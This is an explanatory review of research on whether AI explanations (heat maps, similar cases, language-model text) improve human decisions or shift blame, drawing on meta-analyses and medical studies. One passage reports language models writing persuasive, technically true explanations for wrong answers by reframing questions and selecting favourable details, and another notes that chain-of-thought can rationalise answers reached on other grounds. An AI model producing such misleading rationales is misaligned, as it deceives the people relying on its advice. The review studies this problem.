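# When AI explanations fail to improve decisions or shift the blame for them

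## AI explanations and the two things expected of them

An AI explanation is information presented with an AI system's output as the reason for that output. Explanations matter most where an AI advises and a person decides. For example, a dermatologist has to decide which of two forms of rosacea a patient has. She writes down her diagnosis, then sees a language model's answer and the passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports that the model cites for it. She judges whether the passages support the answer, then keeps or changes her diagnosis.

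In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, before and after seeing a model's answer and its sources. After seeing them, physicians corrected a wrong answer 110 times and gave up a correct one 23 times. Cited passages are explanations only in a loose sense, because they give reasons to believe an answer but don't describe what the model computed. Explainable AI (XAI) researchers develop methods meant to describe that computation, because many accurate models work in ways that nobody can understand just by inspecting the model.

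### Kinds of explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) lists three types of explanation as the most common in decision support: feature attribution, counterfactual and example-based.

A feature attribution marks which parts of the input most influenced the output. For the mole, it might be a heat map that highlights an irregular border; for a text, it is usually a set of highlighted words. The colours represent a score for each pixel or word, which can be computed in several ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main ones for text. Some methods delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Others compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the complex model's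 behaviour around a single input and takes the scores from the simple model. Scores for single words miss some of what matters. When a system checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence, the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both texts, which a score for one word cannot express.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, it might state that the system would have called a mole harmless if the mole had been four millimetres across instead of seven. This kind of explanation also suits the person the decision is about, since a rejected loan applicant can act on the information that a slightly higher income would have meant approval.

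An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and leaves the user to compare them with the current one. For a mole classed as melanoma, it might show photographs of five other moles that the system classed the same way, perhaps with the biopsy results.

Language models have made a fourth kind of explanation common, free text such as "The border is irregular and the colour uneven, which points to melanoma." Sun classifies these texts by whether the model writes them before its answer, after it or together with it. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, belongs to the first group. The order matters because a text written after the answer cannot have influenced it. A text written before the answer could have, but Sun warns that even a coherent chain of steps may rationalise an answer that the model reached on other grounds.

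Sun therefore distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how coherent and convincing people find it. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. Utility is whether it helps someone achieve a goal, such as a more accurate decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or useful, and this happens most easily with fluent text.

An explanation may come from the model itself or from something added to it. Some models can be read directly. For example, a linear model might give fixed points for diameter, colour and border, add them up and refer every patient above a threshold. The points already explain the referral, so nothing needs to be added. For a model that cannot be read this way, a separate method or a further text can supply a post-hoc explanation after the output. Users often cannot tell which kind of explanation they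 have. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which an AI highlighted words to help people judge whether beer reviews were positive. In the pilot, the highlights came directly from the weights of a simple, readable classifier. In the main study, they came from LIME, a post-hoc method, applied to a neural language model. Participants saw coloured words on a screen in both cases.

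A post-hoc explanation and the answer it explains can each be wrong independently, so people may get a misleading reason for a correct answer or a convincing reason for a wrong one. A readable model avoids misleading explanations because anyone can follow how it reaches an answer, but that answer can still be wrong if the model relies on the wrong factors.

### What people expect an explanation to do

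One expectation, described by Bansal and colleagues, is that an explanation will help the responsible person see when to follow the AI and when to be sceptical, for instance when the explanation does not make sense. The heat map for the melanoma verdict might highlight a ruler lying beside the mole. The dermatologist knows that a ruler is no sign of cancer, so she would discount the verdict and look again. For this to work, the AI's errors have to be visible in its explanations, and the user has to know enough to recognise them. If the verdict is wrong but the heat map highlights the border of the mole, where a dermatologist would look anyway, the explanation gives her no warning.

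The other expectation is that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to a person. Haag observes that humans are ultimately responsible for outcomes even where AI does much of the work, and that designers often have to provide explanations for transparency and accountability. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement in high-stakes fields, where an expert can override the AI and bears responsibility for the final decision. This arrangement matters to the developer who builds the system, the user who decides with it, and the decision subject, who is the person the decision is about (here, the patient). If the AI misses a melanoma, the patient will want to know who is responsible, and an explanation seems to help. If it showed that the model relied on the ruler and the dermatologist ignored this, she seems to be at fault.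 The developer seems to be at fault if the explanation showed sound medical grounds when the model had in fact relied on the ruler. Without any explanation, it may seem that nobody had both the knowledge and the control that responsibility requires, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

For the user, the hope about responsibility depends on the hope about trust, because she can fairly be held responsible for accepting bad advice only if she had some real means of telling that it was bad. If the explanation gave her none, the file still records that she saw the reasons and agreed, so she can be blamed anyway. An explanation can be more useful to an investigator, who may notice that the ruler is highlighted in two hundred photographs where a doctor with one patient in front of her noticed nothing. That would help to establish what the developer got wrong, but it would not have helped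 the doctor.

### Reliance and complementary performance

In this field, a human-AI team consists of an AI that gives advice and a person who makes the final decision after seeing it. Reliance is whether the person accepts or overrides the advice. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and it doesn't always match reliance, since someone short of time may follow a system she distrusts.

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, while underreliance means rejecting correct advice, which can be just as harmful. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths.

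Researchers count these errors differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the broad definitions just given, and another ten looked only at cases in which one of the person's first answer and the AI's advice was right and the other wrong. Under the narrower definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person over-relies only if she was right at first, received wrong advice and switched. This approach excludes cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept to her own view. A physician who starts out wrong, sees the AI make the same mistake and keeps her answer therefore counts as over-reliant under the broad definition but is left out under the narrow one. The narrow definition also requires a first answer before the advice appears. Schoeffer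 and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may anchor on their first answer.

Complementary performance means that a human-AI team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues argue that this should be the standard, since a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds something. If the team is more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone, leaving the person out would be better, at least for accuracy.

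### How the same accuracy can hide different behaviour

Team accuracy depends on how often the AI is right and on what the person does in each case:

A = p·c + (1 − p)·w

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, c is the share of those cases that the person also gets right, and w is the share of cases the person gets right when the AI is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, this matches Schoeffer and colleagues' breakdown of final accuracy into correct adherence (p·c) plus correct overrides ((1 − p)·w).

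In an invented example, an AI is right in 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, the user decides correctly in 90% of the cases where the AI is right (c = 0.90) and 40% of those where it is wrong (w = 0.40). That makes 720 + 80 = 800 correct decisions, an accuracy of 80%. Adding explanations makes the advice more convincing whether it is right or wrong, so c rises to 0.94 and w falls to 0.24. The user then makes 752 + 48 = 800 correct decisions, and accuracy is still 80%.

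An experiment that reported only accuracy would show no effect. But the user now accepts about 90% of the advice, up from 84%. She rejects good advice less often, and she also lets through 152 of the AI's 200 errors instead of 120. If she was there to catch those errors, she has become markedly worse at that.

Whether the trade pays depends on p. The explanation adds 4 points to c and takes 16 from w, so it breaks even only when the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. With the same invented values of c and w, other levels of AI accuracy give these results:

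| AI alone | Team without explanations | Team with explanations | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 87% | +2 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 70% | 66% | −4 points |

In the top row, the explanations help the team, but it still does worse than the AI alone, and in the bottom row they make the team do worse. If the user alone would score 68% in the bottom row (another invented figure), the team achieves complementary performance without explanations but not with them.

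Schoeffer and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to reliance, or how often a person accepts an AI's recommendations. In their example, an AI is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person accepts seven of its recommendations. Her acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy, but her own accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven she accepts. The researchers also derive the minimum acceptance rate needed to match the AI's accuracy. If an AI is 90% accurate, a person who accepts fewer than 80% of its recommendations will be less accurate than the AI, however well she chooses which to accept. She overrides more than 20% of the recommendations, but only 10% are wrong, so she introduces more errors than she corrects.

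When there are more than two possible answers, an explanation that exposes an AI's mistake does not necessarily reveal the correct answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people sorting images into 1,000 classes, both of whom can tell perfectly when the AI is correct. One person's strategy gives an expected accuracy of 82%, the other's 55%. Both follow the AI whenever it is right, so the difference comes entirely from how often they find the correct answer after rejecting a wrong one.

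The table simplifies by holding c and w fixed while p changes, whereas real users adjust to the system. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-rely on unreliable automation. But the results still depend on p, and researchers often choose p in an experiment. Bansal and colleagues picked their reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of them, close to the accuracy of unaided people, because the earlier studies they examined had used AIs far more accurate than the participants. A convincing explanation from a very accurate AI will tend to raise team accuracy even if it does nothing to help anyone recognise an error.

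## Whether explanations raise the accuracy of human-AI teams

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to that of its users, which gave explanations a chance to improve the team's accuracy. When an AI is far more accurate than its user, the user does best by copying it, and the AI makes few errors that an explanation could expose. A person and an AI of similar accuracy can correct each other if they make different mistakes.

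### An AI about as good as its users

The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, and others did the same for 50 book reviews. The rest answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In pilots, unaided people got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. The AI got 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Participants in the review tasks earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI. They also learned after each review whether they had judged it correctly.

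The researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions. One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For the reviews, the researchers had adjusted this percentage to match how often the AI was right. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. One-sided explanations highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, while two-sided explanations also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. No automated method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the AI's top answer or its top two.

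Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, list the average accuracy in each condition:

| What participants saw | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI answer and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| The same plus a one-sided explanation | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
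| The same plus a two-sided explanation | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| The same plus an adaptive explanation from the AI | 88% | 92% | not tested |
| The same plus an adaptive explanation written by a person | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

The figures in the table are approximate. Bansal and colleagues report a 2.2% gain over unaided participants from the confidence display on book reviews, but the gain calculated from the table is 3.4%. Differences of about a point between rows therefore mean little.

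Every team achieved complementary performance, including those that saw only the confidence display. One-sided explanations did not significantly change accuracy on any task compared with the confidence display (p = .24 for beer, .22 for books and .64 for the LSAT).

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw one-sided explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. As in the invented example of 1,000 cases, the gains and losses offset each other, so the averages were nearly identical.

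Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, participants who saw one-sided explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so participants would have noticed some obvious mistakes and learned to discount the AI's advice. Participants' own accounts fit this reading. In a sample from the book task, 30% described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for the beer task and 11% for the LSAT task. The reading is plausible, but the researchers formed it after seeing the results.

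The researchers designed the adaptive explanations to combine the benefits of both formats. People saw a one-sided explanation when the AI's confidence was high and a two-sided one when it was low. In the review tasks, the dividing line was the median confidence, about 89%. The AI was right on 24 of 25 reviews above that line and 18 of 25 below it. As intended, participants agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence cases, but final accuracy was not significantly higher than with the confidence display on any task. Explanations written by a person did no better than those from the AI, although more participants rated them useful.

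One problem was that even the AI's low-confidence answers were usually right. Participants had to work out which seven of the 25 recommendations below the dividing line were wrong. Above it, only one of 25 was wrong, and the one-sided explanations gave participants only reasons to accept. Another problem was that the format of an adaptive explanation depended on the AI's confidence, which participants could already see as a number on the screen. Switching formats could make them pay more attention to that number, but it gave them no new information about when the AI was likely to be wrong.

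Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In the sample of written accounts that the researchers coded, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 described using them to test the AI's reasoning, while 29 used them to read faster, a benefit that a study of accuracy does not measure.

### The choice of comparison group

Many earlier researchers had reported that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues went back to eight such results and added the accuracy of the AI working alone. Four of them are easy to compare, because the researchers measured plain accuracy:

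| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2019) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2020) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

On the first task, teams given explanations scored 23.5 points higher than people working alone but 12.4 points lower than the AI alone. People could make that gain over working alone without any skill in telling good advice from bad. A participant who followed the AI on a random two-thirds of the reviews and judged the rest herself with 51.1% accuracy would score about 75% on average, almost exactly what the real teams achieved.

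Comparing a human-AI team with an unaided person measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers need a control group that receives the same AI's advice without the explanation. Comparing the team with the AI alone tests whether the person adds anything.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan et al., 2020) compared people working without AI, with AI predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. The explanations were rules listing the features of a case that were enough to determine the AI's answer, whatever the other features were. On a task about people's income, average accuracy was 64% without AI, 70% with predictions, and 73% with predictions and explanations. A researcher who left out the predictions-only group would have attributed the full nine-point gain to explainable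 AI, although six of those points came from the predictions.

The second task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. People scored about 64% with or without the AI's predictions, and 60% when they also saw explanations. The same kind of explanation was associated with a three-point rise in accuracy on the first task and a four-point fall on the second, with 50 people in each group. Alufaisan and colleagues concluded that the predictions tended to help and that the explanations had no specific benefit.

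The control group can also see more than the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues showed theirs the AI's confidence, because most models can easily produce a confidence score and it often helps predict their errors. An explanation may improve accuracy compared with the answer alone, but not compared with the answer and a confidence score. A developer deciding whether to build an explanation needs the second comparison, which many studies don't include.

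### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines results from many experiments, which is useful here because most of the experiments are too small to detect a modest effect on their own. The three meta-analyses discussed below all use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points and a g of 0.1 means 1 point. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to isolate the effect of explanations, the standard deviation was mostly between 5 and 12 points.

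Schemmer and colleagues found nine articles that met their criteria. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Haag covered 27 articles, all on classification tasks. Here are their main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Vaccaro and colleagues | Haag |
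|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.59 [0.39, 0.79] | 0.64 [0.53, 0.74] | 0.52 [0.28, 0.76] |
| Advice with explanation against advice without | 0.07 [−0.15, 0.30] | no direct estimate | 0.09 [0.01, 0.16] |
| Team against the better of person and AI | not estimated | −0.23 [−0.39, −0.07] | not estimated |

The top row gives strong evidence that AI support makes people more accurate, but almost none about the effect of explanations. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag cover teams that had explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues cover teams with and without them.

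The middle row isolates the effect of explanations, which is small. Schemmer and colleagues had only 11 comparisons with 999 observations, so their interval is consistent with a moderate benefit or a slight harm. Their largest positive effect, 1.36, came from an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on choosing insulin doses, with 15 people in one group and eight in the control. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence displays as explanations. Two of the 11 comparisons tested confidence displays, and both effects were near zero. Dropping those two and keeping the other weights would raise the average only from 0.07 to about 0.09.

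Haag had far more data, with 4,589 participants in the comparison with unaided people and 7,706 in the comparison with AI advice alone. Adding explanations had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02) of 0.09, which is about one percentage point if scores vary by 10 points. The effect held up when Haag removed any single study or the five most unusual results.

The result held up less well when Haag accounted for study quality. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its conduct or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were missing information about how researchers had assigned people to groups, participants dropped after assignment, and no analysis plan fixed in advance. The estimated effect of adding explanations to AI advice was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Excluding the high-risk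 studies lowered the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero.

This pattern did not appear in the comparison with unaided people, where the low-risk studies had the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37). Weak studies therefore don't seem to account for the benefit of AI support, though they may well account for some of the apparent benefit of explanations. Only four studies had a high risk of bias, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure for that group.

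The type of explanation made no detectable difference. Haag estimated effects, relative to AI advice alone, of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactual ones. Only the first differs significantly from zero, but that doesn't show that feature attributions work better than the other types. The differences among the three are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49), and the intervals for the other two include a benefit as large as that of feature attributions. Haag's control groups were also mixed, since some saw only the AI's answer and others also saw its confidence.

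An average effect near zero can mean that explanations never matter or that they help in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated, from few studies, that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. In Haag's larger set, five unusual results accounted for most of the variation, and without them the studies agreed fairly closely on a small benefit of about 0.10. The evidence for large effects in either direction is therefore thin, at least for the classification tasks that researchers have studied. The two analyses also drew on some of the same articles, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

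Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments in which human-AI teams had explanations with experiments in which they did not, and found no significant difference in results. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the experiments may differ in other ways too. A reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, links explanations to better results where participants also learned whether they had been right.

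In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, team performance did depend on who was more accurate alone. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was more accurate (0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that Cabrera and colleagues ran with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, much of the help that designers hope an explanation will give comes from knowing the subject.

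### Dermatologists and melanoma

Bansal and colleagues tested online workers on everyday tasks and warned that their results might not carry over to experts in fields such as medical diagnosis. Two experiments with dermatologists who diagnosed melanoma had different results. In the experiment published in 2024, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not make the dermatologists more accurate. In the experiment published in 2025, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with advice alone.

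The profession, the disease and the comparison group were the same in both experiments, so none of these can explain the difference. The choice of images might explain it, because the effect of a convincing explanation depends on how often the AI is right about the cases shown. The difference might also be due to chance. If dermatologists' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumed figure), the difference between the averages of two separate groups of 76 would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. If explanations added one or two points, some experiments of this size would show a significant gain and others would not.

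A gain of 2.8 points is about one more correct diagnosis in every 36, which would be worth having in a cancer clinic. It is larger than the average effect in the meta-analyses, but a single experiment's result can easily differ that much from the average. The overall gain also doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or only accepted more of its correct advice.

### Whether participants could have done better

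Besides measuring accuracy, researchers often conclude that participants trusted the AI too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that most experiments cannot support such conclusions because participants were not given the information they needed to decide well.

Their standard comes from decision theory. A participant faces an unknown state of the world θ, such as whether a flight will be delayed, and sees some information about it. She chooses an action a, and a scoring rule S(a, θ) fixes what that action earns in each state. If she knows how the information relates to the state, she can work out the probability q(θ) of each state. The best decision is the action with the highest expected score:

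Σ q(θ) · S(a, θ), summed over all states θ

The best decision can still turn out badly, as when someone takes an umbrella because of a sound forecast and the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge people against the best use of the information they had, rather than by the outcome alone, which also depends on luck.

One of their examples is an imagined study in which an AI predicts flight delays with 80% accuracy, and participants aren't told how common delays are. Suppose, to add numbers to the example, that the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time. If only one flight in ten is delayed, it is correct about 31% of the time, because there are so many punctual flights that false warnings outnumber correct ones. A sensible person would follow the warning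 in the first case and ignore it in the second. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can only guess, so a researcher who counts her errors as overreliance is faulting her for lacking information she was never given.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, and the researchers in all 39 had drawn conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven of these studies gave participants enough information in every condition, and three did so in some conditions. Another 25 did not give enough in any condition, and the remaining four reported too little to tell. Only seven of the 39 consistently used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers.

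When researchers pay participants by one rule and judge them by another, the two rules can favour different decisions. Bansal and colleagues' experiment has a mild version of this problem, because they analysed average accuracy but paid extra for scores above 90% and 95%. A participant just short of a threshold might have had reason to gamble on overriding the AI, even if that lowered her expected accuracy.

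If researchers rely on participants' own knowledge instead of spelling everything out, Hullman and colleagues argue, the experiment also tests how closely participants' prior beliefs match the researchers' data. How much this matters depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues chose unambiguous reviews, so anyone could find the right answer by reading carefully. A defendant's file, however, can't show for certain whether he will reoffend. Even a perfect reasoner would make many errors on that task, so people may fail to improve only because the information doesn't allow greater accuracy.

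The objection does not undermine the main results on accuracy. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that AI support changed people's accuracy, even if nobody told the participants how to decide well. The same holds for explanations, so the small average gain over AI advice alone and the lack of a significant gain over a confidence display both remain valid findings. The comparison of teams with the AI alone also remains valid, because it only requires counting correct answers.

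People who saw one-sided explanations of beer reviews and LSAT questions did worse when the AI was wrong. For a patient or a loan applicant, that is harmful whether or not the user reasoned well. But the user was not necessarily careless or irrational. If an AI is right 84% of the time and nothing in a particular case suggests an error, accepting its advice is the best decision available, even though the advice will be wrong in 16 cases out of 100. To call those acceptances a failure of judgement, researchers would have to show that participants could have told these cases from the rest.

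## How explanations make people accept wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues found that when an AI misjudged a beer review or an LSAT question, participants did worse if they had seen a one-sided explanation of its answer. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in skin diagnosis, chest X-rays and the screening of project ideas, often using full-sentence explanations written by a language model.

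Suppose an image classifier labels a harmless mole as melanoma, and a language model is then given the task of writing an explanation that supports the label. The explanation cites features that fit melanoma, which are usually easy to find because many harmless moles are slightly uneven in shape or colour. People who give specific, well-written reasons have usually thought about the question, so the patient takes the explanation as a sign that the diagnosis is sound and accepts it. If the label had been correct, she would have read an equally good explanation and accepted that diagnosis too.

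The explanation should raise her confidence only if convincing explanations are more common with right advice than with wrong advice. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let q be the probability, before she reads the explanation, that the advice is right. Let r be how many times more likely she would be to see such a convincing explanation if the advice were right than if it were wrong. Her new probability, q′, should then satisfy:

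q′ / (1 − q′) = r · q / (1 − q)

If the explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, r is 1 and she should ignore them. But suppose the AI is right 60% of the time and she assumes r is 3, as it might be for a human doctor's explanations. She will then think the advice is 82% likely to be right, when the true figure is still 60%.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues found that 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions, treated an AI with explanations as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. The researchers argue that AI systems now produce equally persuasive explanations for good and bad recommendations, so readers cannot tell which recommendations are good.

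*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that when language models were asked to explain wrong answers, their explanations made those answers look correct to both people and other language models. The models often reframed the question or selected details that favoured the wrong answer. Neither technique requires a false statement, so a reader who checks each sentence may find nothing wrong.

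### Lay people looking at moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effect with 623 people who had no medical training. Each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole), once with the AI's advice on screen and once without it. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant.

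The researchers randomly assigned people to four versions of the display, all of which showed the AI's prediction. The comparison group's version added only the AI's confidence score, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The others added a heat map, a set of similar images with the same label, or a text in which GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, gave reasons for the classifier's prediction.

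These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with participants' answers without AI. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

| Shown with the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Net change, calculated | Net change, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +6.3 |
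| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +7.7 |

The figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and DHInsights' account of it, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same values for text (13.4 and 21.1) and for the loss without an explanation (14.6).

Across the four displays, the more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad.

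The formula for team accuracy, A = p·c + (1 − p)·w, gives the net change from these columns. The AI was right in 10 of 12 cases, so for text the change is (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1), or about 7.7 points. The gains outweigh the losses because there were five times as many right predictions as wrong ones. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them, and that the overall improvement depended on having a very good model.

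The same formula gives a rough idea of how accurate the AI has to be for the text to help. Compared with the confidence display, text added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. These effects balance when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.58, so the text would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. This is only an illustration, because it uses unadjusted averages and assumes that people would react the same way to a much worse AI.

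On these figures, an AI that bad would not be worth consulting even without explanations, because advice shown with only a confidence score would lower people's accuracy if it was right less than about 63% of the time. So for any AI that improved lay people's average accuracy without explanations, adding the text would have improved it a little more.

The threshold matters more for particular groups of cases. An AI that is right about 83% of all moles may be right about a much smaller share of the unusual ones, and Xu and colleagues found that their AI did poorly on atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. If its accuracy on such cases is below 58% and the patient can't recognise them as unusual, the text makes her more likely to be misled about them.

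An average also counts every mistake equally. The AI's advice helped mostly with ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so an overall gain of 6.1 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. Fewer false alarms are useful, but missing a melanoma is much worse than having a harmless mole examined. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, text and the confidence display would cause equal harm if a mistake after wrong advice did about 3.7 times as much damage as one after right advice.

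The evidence for the extra harm from text is moderate. Xu and colleagues estimated this harm at 4.8 points compared with the confidence display, after adjusting for differences between participants (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). Each participant saw only two wrong predictions, or roughly 310 decisions for each display. The overall differences between displays were not statistically significant. The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident, and that newer models might have a different effect.

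Khanna and colleagues found a similar pattern with a milder downside. Explanations raised the medical students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. By the same arithmetic, the explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall and would lower it only if the AI were right less than 44% of the time. Khanna and colleagues nevertheless call the result a paradox of transparency.

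### Text and heat maps

Doctors can be misled in this way too, and the form of the explanation seems to matter. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 images with the advice alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. The researchers presented these as four different AI models, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

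Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. The text-only group agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Those results compare text with other kinds of explanation. When text was compared with no explanation, the harm was clearest in a smaller group of cases, where the AI's finding was wrong but three radiologists had rated the explanation as largely accurate. In those cases, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

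A written explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In one of Kayser and colleagues' examples, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), yet radiologists rated the explanation highly. A doctor who sees that such a description matches the image may take this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

Poor explanations had the opposite effect. In another example, the AI wrongly suggested that part of the lung had collapsed, and the weak explanation helped clinicians notice the error. When the AI's finding was correct, a poor explanation could lead them to reject it. Heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with no explanation, when a good explanation came with a wrong finding or a poor one with a correct finding.

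Explanation quality had less influence on people who saw only text. They were more likely than the others to follow correct advice even when the text was poor, which helped them in those cases but suggests that they weren't using the text to judge the advice. Adding a heat map seems to have changed that. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the finding, people who saw both text and a heat map were 7.1 points more accurate than people who saw text alone.

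Participants did not notice the problem with text explanations. On average, they ranked the model that gave them highest and the heat-map model lowest. They also judged the heat-map model to be 17% less accurate than the text model, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that asked its doctors which system they preferred would probably end up with the one that misled them most. The participants were not rushing either. They spent 42.8 seconds on an image with text and 36.0 seconds on one with no explanation, though presumably much of the extra time went on reading the text.

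### Explanations with little or no content

If people respond to the mere presence of a reason, even an empty one should affect them. A loan system might recommend rejecting an application "because the analysis of this application favours rejection." Researchers call this a placebic explanation because it looks like an explanation but contains no information. Kayser and colleagues cite Eiband and colleagues' 2019 experiment on placebic explanations as evidence that explanations can unjustifiably raise people's confidence in a model.

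Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate each explanation for accuracy and informativeness, but did not test empty explanations. The advantage of text was most noticeable when explanations were rated poorly. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, lay people did 11.7 points better with text than with heat maps and 9.2 points better than with similar images. Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

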